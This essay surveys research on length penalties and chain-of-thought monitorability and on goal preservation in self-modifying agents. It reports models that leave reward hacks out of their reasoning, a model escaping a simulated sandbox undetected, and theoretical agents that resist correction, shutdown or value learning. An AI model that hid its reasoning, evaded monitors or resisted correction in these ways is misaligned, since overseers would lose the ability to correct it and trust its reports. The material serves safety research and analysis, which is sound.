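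Suppose each rule in the parcel depot takes 50 bits. The original 500 rules then take 25,000 bits, and the rewritten 40 take 2,000. The second part lists the parcels that the rules send to the wrong bin, along with their correct bins. With an efficient code, this list takes about 0.44 bits per parcel for the 500 rules, which misplace 5% of parcels, and 0.59 bits for the 40 rules, which misplace 7%. The 40 rules give the shorter total until the record covers about 161,000 parcels. Beyond that, the 500 rules give the shorter total because the bits they save on corrections exceed the extra bits needed to write them.

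Giving a rule a one-symbol name shortens the total under this code only if the rule recurs, because the total includes the 1,000-bit dictionary entry that defines the symbol. If a program uses the same 1,000-bit routine five times, writing it out each time takes 5,000 bits, while one dictionary entry and five 10-bit names take 1,050.

Someone still has to choose the dictionary's language before the system can influence the choice. Anything built into that language, such as a large standard library, acts as part of the dictionary but isn't counted in the total. The code also ignores running time, and a system can shorten the total by keeping difficult parcels out of the record, as the sorter did when it turned away smudged labels. The length of a correction doesn't reflect how much harm the error causes. Sending a vaccine to the wrong bin adds as many bits as sending a pair of socks there.

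### When a penalty removes a useful check

Length penalties on reasoning models count tokens, and the model can't redefine tokens because the developer fixes the vocabulary. Choosing how much to penalize each token is harder.

Suppose a model checks its work before it answers. The check uses 400 tokens and saves 2% of tasks from failure, and each successful task earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the check lowers the reward by 0.04 per task and raises it by only 0.02, so training removes it. That is an improvement if the reward and the penalty reflect what tasks and tokens are really worth. But if a successful task is really worth 10, removing the check loses 0.2 per task to save 0.04. The developer is then worse off by 0.16 per task, even though the reward has gone up by 0.02.

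In training, the check survives only if the penalty is below 0.02 ÷ 400, or 0.00005 per token. If each failure counts as a loss of 10, the check is worth keeping at any penalty up to 0.0005 per token. A developer who sets the penalty on mathematics problems and then uses the model for medical advice could easily choose a value between these two, and training would then remove a check that was worth keeping.

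A model may also learn to check selectively. If all the rescues come from a tenth of the tasks, and the model can recognise that tenth, checking only those tasks subtracts an average of 0.004 per task and still adds 0.02. Training should then favour selective checking, provided the model tries it before it stops checking altogether.

The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) studied a simple version, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the fraction of the maximum length used. Under this rule, a model can sometimes score best by giving up. If it solves a question one time in five and needs 30% of the maximum length to try, trying earns an average of −0.1, while an immediate wrong answer earns about 0.

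Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three other methods:

- *ThinkPrune* cuts off each response at a fixed limit and scores what is left, so it puts no pressure on responses that are already short enough.
- *L1* puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- A *group length penalty* compares several responses to the same problem. Correct responses gain or lose reward according to how short they are within the group, and wrong ones never gain anything by being short.

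The pressure from a group penalty doesn't end when responses become short, because the shortest correct one still earns more than the others.

### Accuracy and self-checking

Shortening a model's reasoning can make its answers more accurate, up to a point. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained three models in two domains, using several methods of length control at different strengths. Individual answers were most accurate at a medium length. As the reasoning got longer, the model's most common answer kept improving, but individual answers also varied more. The best length can therefore be longer for someone who takes the most common of many answers than for someone who asks once.

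The effect of response length also depends on the question. In tests of three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, *To Think or Not to Think* found that length made little difference on mathematics questions that were easy or very hard for the model. Length mattered on questions the model solved only some of the time, where accuracy peaked near the usual length of a correct response. A uniform length penalty can therefore lower accuracy on those questions, even though it saves tokens on easy ones with little harm.

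Comparing short and long responses can be misleading, because models write more when they are struggling. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in ordinary samples from one Qwen3 model. Among responses that followed the same plan, the effect almost disappeared. However, steps that verified a result were more common in a DeepSeek model's successful attempts, and the same was true of other independently trained reasoning models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that removing padding is safer than removing verification steps.

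Some length penalties seem to make models check their work more selectively rather than stop checking altogether. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models on 13,000 mathematics problems with a length penalty that adapts during training. The models did less redundant checking and were less likely to continue after reaching a correct answer. Accuracy fell very little, even on science questions, programming and other tasks outside the training data.

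Reasoning can also get shorter because a model gets better at checking its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained only to produce answers with models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The second group's reasoning was much shorter, with comparable accuracy across six benchmarks. The paper attributes the shorter reasoning to these models being better at identifying when a solution is likely to be wrong and needs checking.

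Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, so none of these results would reveal the loss in the invented case, where each failure is ten times as bad as the reward reflects. Detecting it would require a test that weights errors by their consequences.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, also helps people supervise it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this monitoring, and its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Under a length penalty, a model gets credit for text that helps it reach an answer, but not for text that only helps an observer.

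Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied a length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary argument it contained and how easily a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. It fell less on competition mathematics (3.869 to 3.628) and on a broad knowledge test (3.958 to 3.872).

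Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. This recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings, so at least part of the loss was avoidable. Training that rewarded longer reasoning was also competitive in this experiment, which suggests that the compressed model had mostly left things out and had not learned a private shorthand.

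Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, with the three kinds of length pressure described above, and tested them on other tasks. The first of their two tests measured whether reading a model's reasoning about one case helped an observer predict its answer to a similar case. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became significantly less helpful. Under L1, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter, and the improvement it gave to the observer's predictions fell from 38% of the maximum possible to about 21%. But under the group penalty, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and slightly more helpful.

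The main problem was that the models had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range, and for only 1% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. No explanation could fix this, because the training had made the underlying rule more erratic. Some of the change may be due to the extra practice on mathematics, since the comparison is with the models before any of this training.

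The second test was whether a monitor could tell that something had improperly influenced an answer. The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the monitor catches real influence and avoids false alarms. When the influence was a user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point. The models still mentioned those opinions, even when their reasoning was very short.

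Heavy compression did more damage on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. With a target of 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that its reasoning had ignored the hint in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. In other responses, the reasoning still included the hint but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how short the reasoning ended up.

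Editing the text without retraining the model gives a rough idea of how much readability is lost from missing words alone. *OwlSight* (2026) removed redundant parts of finished reasoning while keeping the answers and the main logical steps, and its monitor's average score fell from 69.6 to 65.5 out of 100. Readability can therefore fall moderately even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Losses with other causes

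A model's reasoning can become a poor guide to its behaviour even without a length penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. The reward changed their behaviour but gave them no reason to describe the change. Across three tasks, a chain-of-thought monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward.

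Grading a model's reasoning can do similar damage. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the model's reasoning was graded. The share of reward hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of its training runs, but it presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

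The largest recent change is how much models can do without writing down their reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a more varied set of tasks and put Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

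OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to lower *perplexity* in the base model, meaning the model predicts text better. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gives further evidence of the same relationship. Perplexity falls during pretraining, before developers apply any penalty to the length of reasoning, so a length penalty is not the main explanation for the ability. A penalty could still exploit it, since a model that can do a step without writing it loses nothing by leaving it out.

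Shorter text doesn't fully explain the drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability either. The model card, which The Stack quotes, reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models and says that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. If brevity were the only cause, the two models would be about equally monitorable at similar lengths.

AISI tested models' control over what they write by asking them to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. But OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that control fell with more post-training, so the effect probably depends on what the training contains. These tests measure what models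 can do when told to and don't show how often they hide reasoning in ordinary use.

In another AISI test, models were told to escape from a simulated sandbox. The monitor had access only to their actions, so the result has nothing to do with the length of their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all test runs, and the 45% excludes these refusals.

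Changes in architecture also make tokens a worse measure of computation. A *looped* model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token, and draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra works this way. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared four loops with eight in the Ouro family of models. On most tasks, the number of written tokens stayed about the same, and changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in length. Going from four loops to eight roughly doubles the computation behind each token, but a penalty on tokens would be about the same for both models.

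## Whether a planning agent gains by adopting an easier goal

A parcel-sorting agent that plans ahead can predict that it would score perfectly if any bin counted as the right one. Whether this gives it a reason to change its goal depends on whether it judges what happens after the change by its current goal or by the new one.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system will judge a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now, and will therefore try to keep that goal. The best way to maximise a utility function is to have later versions of the system maximise the same one. In one of his examples, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion would give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The changed agent would count a bonfire of books as a success, but the agent deciding whether to accept the change still loves books and would count it as a disaster. The agent therefore has an instrumental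 incentive for *goal preservation*, except in a few odd cases, such as when its utility function takes up a lot of storage.

The argument seems to apply especially to easier goals, because a successor that can succeed with less effort will usually do less for the original goal. A sorter whose goal is to get parcels into the right bins gains nothing from a successor whose goal is met by putting them in any bin.

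### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues tested this argument mathematically in a 2016 paper. In their model, the agent can install any new policy or utility function at any step, in addition to making its ordinary moves. They always measure its performance by its first utility function, u₁, which they assume expresses what the designers want, even if the agent is now maximising something else.

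Let u be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones its action would install. E stands for the expected value, h for the history after the next step, and γ for the discount factor. V is the value of everything after that step, given the policy that the agent expects to be in charge. The paper compares three ways for an agent to value an action:

- A *hedonistic* agent maximises E[u′(h) + γ V(h, π)]. It judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
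- An *ignorant* agent maximises E[u(h) + γ V(h, π)]. It judges the whole future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will stay in charge whatever it installs.
- A *realistic* agent maximises E[u(h) + γ V(h, π′)]. It also judges the whole future by its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how it would act after the change.

Suppose the chess-playing agent finds a typed command for setting its utility function to a constant 1. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent counts only games after the change. The weights on those games are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. If the agent keeps its goal, it wins 60% of its games, so its future is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. With a constant utility function, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so suppose it would win only 5%.

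| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of setting utility to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

By the designers' standard, the future after the change is worth 0.5, whichever agent makes it. The hedonistic agent values that future at 10 because it will count its losses as successes, and the ignorant agent values it at 6 because it expects to keep playing as well as before.

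The three agents also differ in how they treat real improvements. If a new search method would win 62% of games, the realistic agent values it at 6.2 and adopts it. The ignorant agent calculates a value of 6 whether or not it adopts the method, so it has no more reason to install a better policy than a broken one. The hedonistic agent has no reason to improve its chess if it can type the command.

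### Why the theorems hold

According to Theorem 14 in the paper, a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install the constant utility function at every step, whatever moves it makes in the world. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the chess example. The constant function reaches that maximum in every possible future, so no other policy can do better.

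Better foresight would not help this agent. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour. It would know that it would lose nearly every game, but also that each loss would count as 1.

After the change, the agent could make any moves. The paper suggests that, in the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, and might resist anyone who tried to stop it or restore the old function. Alternatively, it might not care whether it was shut down. The paper does not work out which conditions lead to which result.

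In Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that make the same moves but install different successors at one step. It calculates value using only its present policy's moves, the observations that follow, and its present utility function. Under the paper's assumptions, none of these depends on which successor the agent installs.

An ignorant agent therefore values every self-modification the same as making none, so it has no reason to seek or avoid damaging itself. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover modifies itself by driving into a rock and damaging its computer. An ignorant rover would plan the rest of the trip as if its computer still worked, so it might choose that route because it was slightly shorter.

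Theorem 16 gives the positive result that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally by the first utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally and could install a successor that would make a mistake after one particular observation. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so this one mistake gives the successor a lower expected value than the original policy. An optimal policy never picks the option with lower expected value, so it won't install the flawed successor. The same argument applies to the choice each later policy makes.

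The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. A successor could contain terrible instructions for situations that its behaviour rules out. The theorem also allows the agent to change itself, as long as the new policy serves u₁ equally well. Some changes are useful. For example, the Gödel machine, a proposed self-improving program, may rewrite its code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

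In 2012, Bill Hibbard showed a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is true even of ignorant agents, although they have other optimal policies that wreck them. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. A designer who relies on the theorem doesn't need a self-modification penalty, which could easily block useful rewrites along with harmful ones.

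In the parcel depot, a realistic sorter whose utility is the net value J would therefore adopt the 40 rules but would not switch to a goal that counts every bin as correct.

### The price of keeping a goal

A realistic agent refuses a better goal for the same reason it refuses an easier one. Suppose the chess agent's designers want to correct it so that it gives beginners an enjoyable game, and the corrected agent would win 30% of the time. By the original utility function, the correction reduces the value of the agent's future from 6 to 3. If the agent could block the correction, it would give up anything worth less than 3 to do so. Everitt and colleagues' model doesn't include people who change the agent from outside, but they list resistance to correction as a problem with realistic agents.

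*Value learning* can fail for a similar reason. Designers who can't write down what they want might build an agent that starts with a rough utility function and revises it as it learns about people. If learning changes the utility function itself, the realistic agent judges each future revision by its current rough version. By that standard, the revisions will make its later self pursue the wrong goals, so the agent gains by modifying itself to stop learning.

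A realistic agent may also remove its own exploration. Suppose the chess agent plays a random opening in one game out of ten, and expects to win 40% of those games and 60% of the others. Its future is worth 5.8, and deleting the random openings raises this to 6. But those estimates could be wrong, and the agent would find that out by playing the random games.

Tampering with the inputs to the utility function is a separate problem, and Theorem 16 does not rule it out. In the paper's example, the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives through the text interface. If the agent altered the chess program to report a win after every game, the utility function would stay the same and would return 1 every time. A realistic agent would value this at 10, as much as the hedonistic agent expected from the typed command.

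Omohundro's robot, which records its wins in a register, has the same problem if its goal is to maximize the number in that register. He thought designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what should happen in the world. Goal preservation doesn't help them do this, because a realistic agent protects whatever utility function they wrote, including any mistakes in it.

### Agents that choose slightly wrongly

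Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always finds the best action, which no bounded agent can do in a complicated world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but let the agent choose actions whose value is below the best by up to a small amount, ε.

In the worst case, after t steps in which the agent could modify itself, the value it loses from that point on is

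min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

up to a constant factor. The second term is the most that any future can be worth, so the loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a loss of 0.01 at the first step, about 1 at step 45, and the maximum of 10 at about step 67.

Such a small error can do so much damage because of discounting. A successor could play perfect chess for 66 games and then lose every game on purpose. Measured from game 67, the loss is 10 units, but the agent choosing at the start multiplies it by 0.9⁶⁶, which reduces it to just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore install this successor.

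The loss is therefore very small by the original agent's own discounted calculation. It falls on people who still rely on the system at step 67 and care about the games played from then on. Tětek and colleagues take these people's point of view, so their measure doesn't discount the loss back to the start.

The formula also shows how much more accuracy or patience would help:

| ε | γ | Most that can be lost | Step at which the bound reaches it |
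|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 10 | 89 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 918 |

Making the agent ten times more accurate delays the worst case by only 22 steps. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 delays it by more than 800 steps, because the agent then gives more weight to distant damage when it chooses a successor.

Errors of knowledge don't compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues considered perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or the wrong discount factor. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss is about 0.2 for the wrong utility function and 1.65 for the wrong beliefs, however long the agent runs. The same bounds apply to an agent that can't modify itself. A perfect optimiser won't install a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken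 standard, so the original mistake doesn't lead to larger ones. If the agent also makes errors of choice, however small, exponential loss becomes possible again.

These are all worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly. The model gives the agent unlimited power to modify itself, and the bound allows its errors to be the most harmful kind. Random errors would rarely produce a successor with a flaw that first appears at game 67. A systematic weakness could do so more often. For example, an agent that tested each rewrite on only 50 games would miss any flaw that first appeared later.

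The model also leaves out people who could step in and repair the agent. Tětek and colleagues regard their result as a further argument for research on agents that accept correction. An agent that chooses imperfectly may need outside correction to stay on course, and a realistic agent has a reason to resist it, which makes the drawback of the realistic design more serious.

### The timing problem

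The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they judge the future by their present goal. Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational in the relevant sense.

That sense is instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues call this *means-rationality* and distinguish it from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for goal preservation is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is supposed to apply to a superintelligence with almost any goal. So its defenders can't assume the agent has good reasons for its goal, and must rely on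 means-rationality alone.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. It doesn't require the agent to have any particular goal.
2. An agent is therefore means-irrational only if it fails to serve a goal that it has at the time.
3. An agent that abandons a goal does not fail to achieve it until later, when the goal has gone.
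4. At that point the goal is no longer the agent's, so means-rationality doesn't require the agent to do anything for it.

It follows that abandoning a goal is never means-irrational. This doesn't mean that agents will give up their goals, and keeping a goal may still make an agent more likely to achieve it.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's cases, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she leaves it half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she was not means-irrational on either day, because she worked towards her goal while she had it and no longer had it on the second day.

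The obvious objection is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knew this wouldn't happen unless she kept wanting it. Pressing the button was therefore a necessary means to a goal she had at the time.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this and replied that a goal is a special kind of means. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she will lack something she needs, for instance by throwing away the paint. But if she will lack the goal itself, she will never fail at a goal she has. They hold that means-rationality doesn't prohibit setting oneself up for that kind of failure.

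This reply treats means-irrationality as failure to achieve one's goal, which seems to be the wrong test. If someone takes every sensible step to get a wall painted and a flood defeats her, she has failed without being irrational. She would have been irrational if she had done nothing, even if a helpful neighbour had painted the wall for her. The test should be whether a person takes the means her goal requires, given what she knows when she decides. By that test, leaving the button alone is no better than throwing away the paint, because either way Marian knowingly prevents something she wants.

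The argument is stronger if means-rationality forbids only conflicts among a person's intentions and beliefs. Suppose someone intends to catch a train to the coast and knows that she needs a ticket, but doesn't intend to buy one. She can resolve this conflict by buying a ticket or by giving up the trip, so on this view means-rationality allows her to give up her goal. But being allowed to give it up doesn't give her a motive to do so. If she wants to get to the coast, she has a reason to buy the ticket, even if staying at home would make her intentions and beliefs equally consistent.

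### What the agent adds up

Writing down what an agent maximises makes the disagreement easier to locate. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and V_t the agent's way of valuing states at that time. Let t0 be the moment of decision. The agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

Σ V_t(s_t)  or  Σ V_t0(s_t)

The left-hand total scores each state by the goal the agent will have in that state, while the right-hand total scores every state by the goal the agent has when it decides. Suppose a finished blue wall is worth 1 to Marian on the second day. If she maximises the right-hand total, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, so she presses it.

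If she maximises the left-hand total, the value of not pressing depends on what she will want instead. Because she already has a paintbrush, a new goal of owning one would also be worth 1, without a second day's work. An agent of this kind therefore has a reason to look for the easiest goal available, just as the hedonistic chess agent does.

Southan and colleagues don't need to assume that Marian is like this. Their argument fits better with an agent that tries to avoid failing at any goal it has at the time. Marian then has no failures whether she presses the button and finishes the wall or lets the goal lapse, so the two options tie. They also tied for the ignorant chess agent, but because it doesn't foresee how it will behave after the change. Marian foresees her behavior perfectly but doesn't count the unpainted wall as a failure.

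Both sides can accept that an agent that maximises the right-hand total will normally preserve its goal. They disagree about whether having a goal means valuing the future in this way. In the ordinary sense of "goal", it seems to. If Marian's wish for a blue wall leads her to buy paint and put up a ladder but has no influence on whether she presses the button, it is an oddly limited wish. We can still imagine an agent whose goal guides its work but not its decisions about the goal itself, and the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to cover very unfamiliar minds.

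The timing problem therefore doesn't undermine Theorem 16, which applies only to agents that judge the future by their present utility function. Everitt and colleagues say Omohundro's argument works only if agents do this and can anticipate the effects of self-modification. The timing problem is more of a threat to the claim that any intelligent agent would judge the future this way simply because it is rational.

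An agent must also care somewhat about the future to have a reason to keep its goal. Suppose the typed command changes the chess agent's policy only in later games. A realistic agent then expects a loss of γ × 0.55 ÷ (1 − γ) from the change, where γ is its discount factor and 0.55 is the drop in its chance of winning each later game. The loss is 4.95 when γ is 0.9, about 0.06 when γ is 0.1, and zero when γ is 0. Even a little concern for the next game therefore gives a perfect optimiser some reason to keep its goal, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 that makes errors of up to 0.1 might still give it up.

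### Goals drawn at random

Omohundro's argument shows that an agent has a reason to keep its goal, but not how often that reason will determine what the agent does. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study this question. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asked which choices those desires would make rational.

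In one simple decision, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to choose *a*. If she cares only about the prizes, she is equally likely to prefer either one. If she prefers *a*, she is indifferent because she will get it either way. If she prefers *b*, she should keep her desires, so changing them is never the better option.

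Gallow also considered a version in which Sia may care about the change itself, so she can value getting *a* with her old desires differently from getting *a* with new ones. She then compares three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can take the better of the first two. Gallow concluded that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and two of the three involve keeping her desires. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven.

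These figures depend on the structure of the choice. Sia favours keeping her desires because this leaves several outcomes open, while changing them leads to only one. Gallow found that the same mechanism favours choices that leave more choices for later, whether or not they have anything to do with her desires. He also gave a two-button counterexample in which Sia can pursue her goal only by pressing a button that changes it.

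Gallow thought the mechanism was general enough to apply to many other decisions, and called desire preservation the most plausible item on Nick Bostrom's list of convergent means. But he didn't assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so his result doesn't show how often the bias would matter in practice. Other considerations can also outweigh the bias. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, as Gallow points out, but the time it would take and the risk of failure keep most people from trying. Guarding a goal also takes time and resources that an agent could otherwise use to pursue it.

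He found no similar bias towards self-improvement. An agent with random desires is slightly more likely to choose actions with predictable consequences, and one that makes itself more intelligent may be unable to predict its later choices. If anything, this counts against such changes, but not against a rewrite whose effects the agent can estimate and that serves its particular goal.

Two papers from 2026 discuss these arguments in connection with AI shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts Gallow's point that random desires produce biases rather than guarantees, but argues that an agent's reason to keep operating can come directly from its goal. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early reduces how much of it the agent achieves, and we can establish this without surveying other possible goals. The same reasoning applies to Marian, whose wall takes two days. However,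 the argument also depends on the premise that the agent counts the shortfall as a loss. Southan and colleagues would deny that premise for an agent that has dropped the goal by the time the shortfall occurs.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and something that helps with one may interfere with another. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know not only that survival would help with one goal, but also what else the agent values and how much. Thorstad's argument is about self-preservation, but arguments for goal preservation have the same gap. Judged by its original goal, the chess agent loses 3 units if its designers correct it. If it also values going along with their corrections at 4 units, it should accept the correction.

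An agent with that second value would not meet the conditions of Theorem 16. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility depends on moves and observations and never on self-modifications, so their agents can't value accepting a correction for its own sake. Thorstad discusses a similar assumption in a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that expects to prefer what happens if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Some natural ways to avoid Thornley's conclusion reject that condition.

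## When a simpler goal serves the original one

Even defenders of goal preservation accept that an agent can sometimes serve its goal best by changing it. Omohundro gave three cases, all of which depend on the utility function being physically stored in the agent's memory. In the first, the goal is about the stored function itself. For example, an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero does best by overwriting that function. Omohundro thought that probably no one would want to design such a system. In the second, the function takes up so much storage that the agent does better by deleting a portion it doesn't expect to use. In the third, the agent changes its goal so that others will see the change and treat it better.

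Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a similar list. He adds that an agent may want to acquire certain values, such as compassion, and that others may have preferences about its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes cases where pressure from others is severe, such as a very poor system that accepts a marketer's payment to start promoting products, or a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction, but it calls such situations "rare and artificial".

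In all these cases the agent judges the change by its current goal, as the realistic chess agent did. The chess agent kept its goal because the model of Everitt and colleagues leaves out everything that would make a change worthwhile. In the model, storing a utility function uses no resources, and the agent's observations never depend on which function it installs, so nobody can react to its goal.

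### Dropping part of a goal

Of Omohundro's three cases, only the storage case gives an agent a general reason to make its goal simpler. Bostrom's condition is that the cost of storing or processing part of a utility function is large compared to the chance that this part will make a difference. The agent then has an instrumental reason to "simplify its goal content". But a cost and a chance are in different units, and even a tiny chance matters if enough depends on it. The comparison therefore also needs the amount at stake:

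drop the part if k > p × L

Here k is how much the agent loses by keeping the part for a day, and p is the chance on any day that the part would change what the agent does. L is how much the agent would lose on such a day, measured by its original goal, if it acted without the part.

Suppose a parcel depot opens for 100 days around Christmas. The sorter's goal includes a clause that live animals must go to a heated room. Checking parcels for animals loses 0.01 units of value a day. The chance that an animal arrives is 0.0001 a day, and leaving one in a cold bin loses 50 units. Over the season, dropping the clause saves 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit and loses an expected 100 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.5 units. The sorter should therefore drop the clause, even when judged by its original goal, which includes the animals.

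If the true chance is ten times higher, the expected loss is 5 units and the saving is still 1, so dropping the clause loses a net 4 units. That is eight times what the sorter expected to gain in the first case. The two options break even at a chance of 0.0002 a day, only twice the sorter's original estimate.

The sorter can't easily learn from experience which case applies. Even at the higher chance, about 90% of seasons pass without a live animal. If none arrived, the sorter would need about 15,000 working days of records to be 95% confident that the chance was below the break-even point.

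The problem gets worse when a goal has many rare clauses. Suppose there are 20 with the same costs and stakes, ten with the lower chance and ten with the higher. After one season, about nine of the ten higher-chance clauses, which are worth keeping, will have had no effect, along with nearly all the lower-chance ones. If the sorter drops every clause that had no effect, it can expect to gain about 5 units next season from dropping the lower-chance clauses and lose about 36 from dropping the others.

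Deleting part of a goal is also riskier than deleting a rule. If the planner PRODIGY discarded a useful control rule, it took longer to solve problems, and it could detect this from its own timings. A sorter that has deleted the animal clause from its goal puts a puppy in a cold bin and records a correctly sorted parcel. It can't detect the mistake from later experience, because it would need the deleted clause to recognize it.

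The sorter usually has a better option than deleting the clause. It could keep the clause but stop checking every parcel, which changes its procedure without changing its goal. It would then still use the heated room if it happened to hear barking. Deleting the clause as well would save only the memory it takes up. Omohundro thought the case where storage matters was "probably not so likely", and he seems to be right for a goal that fits in a few pages of text.

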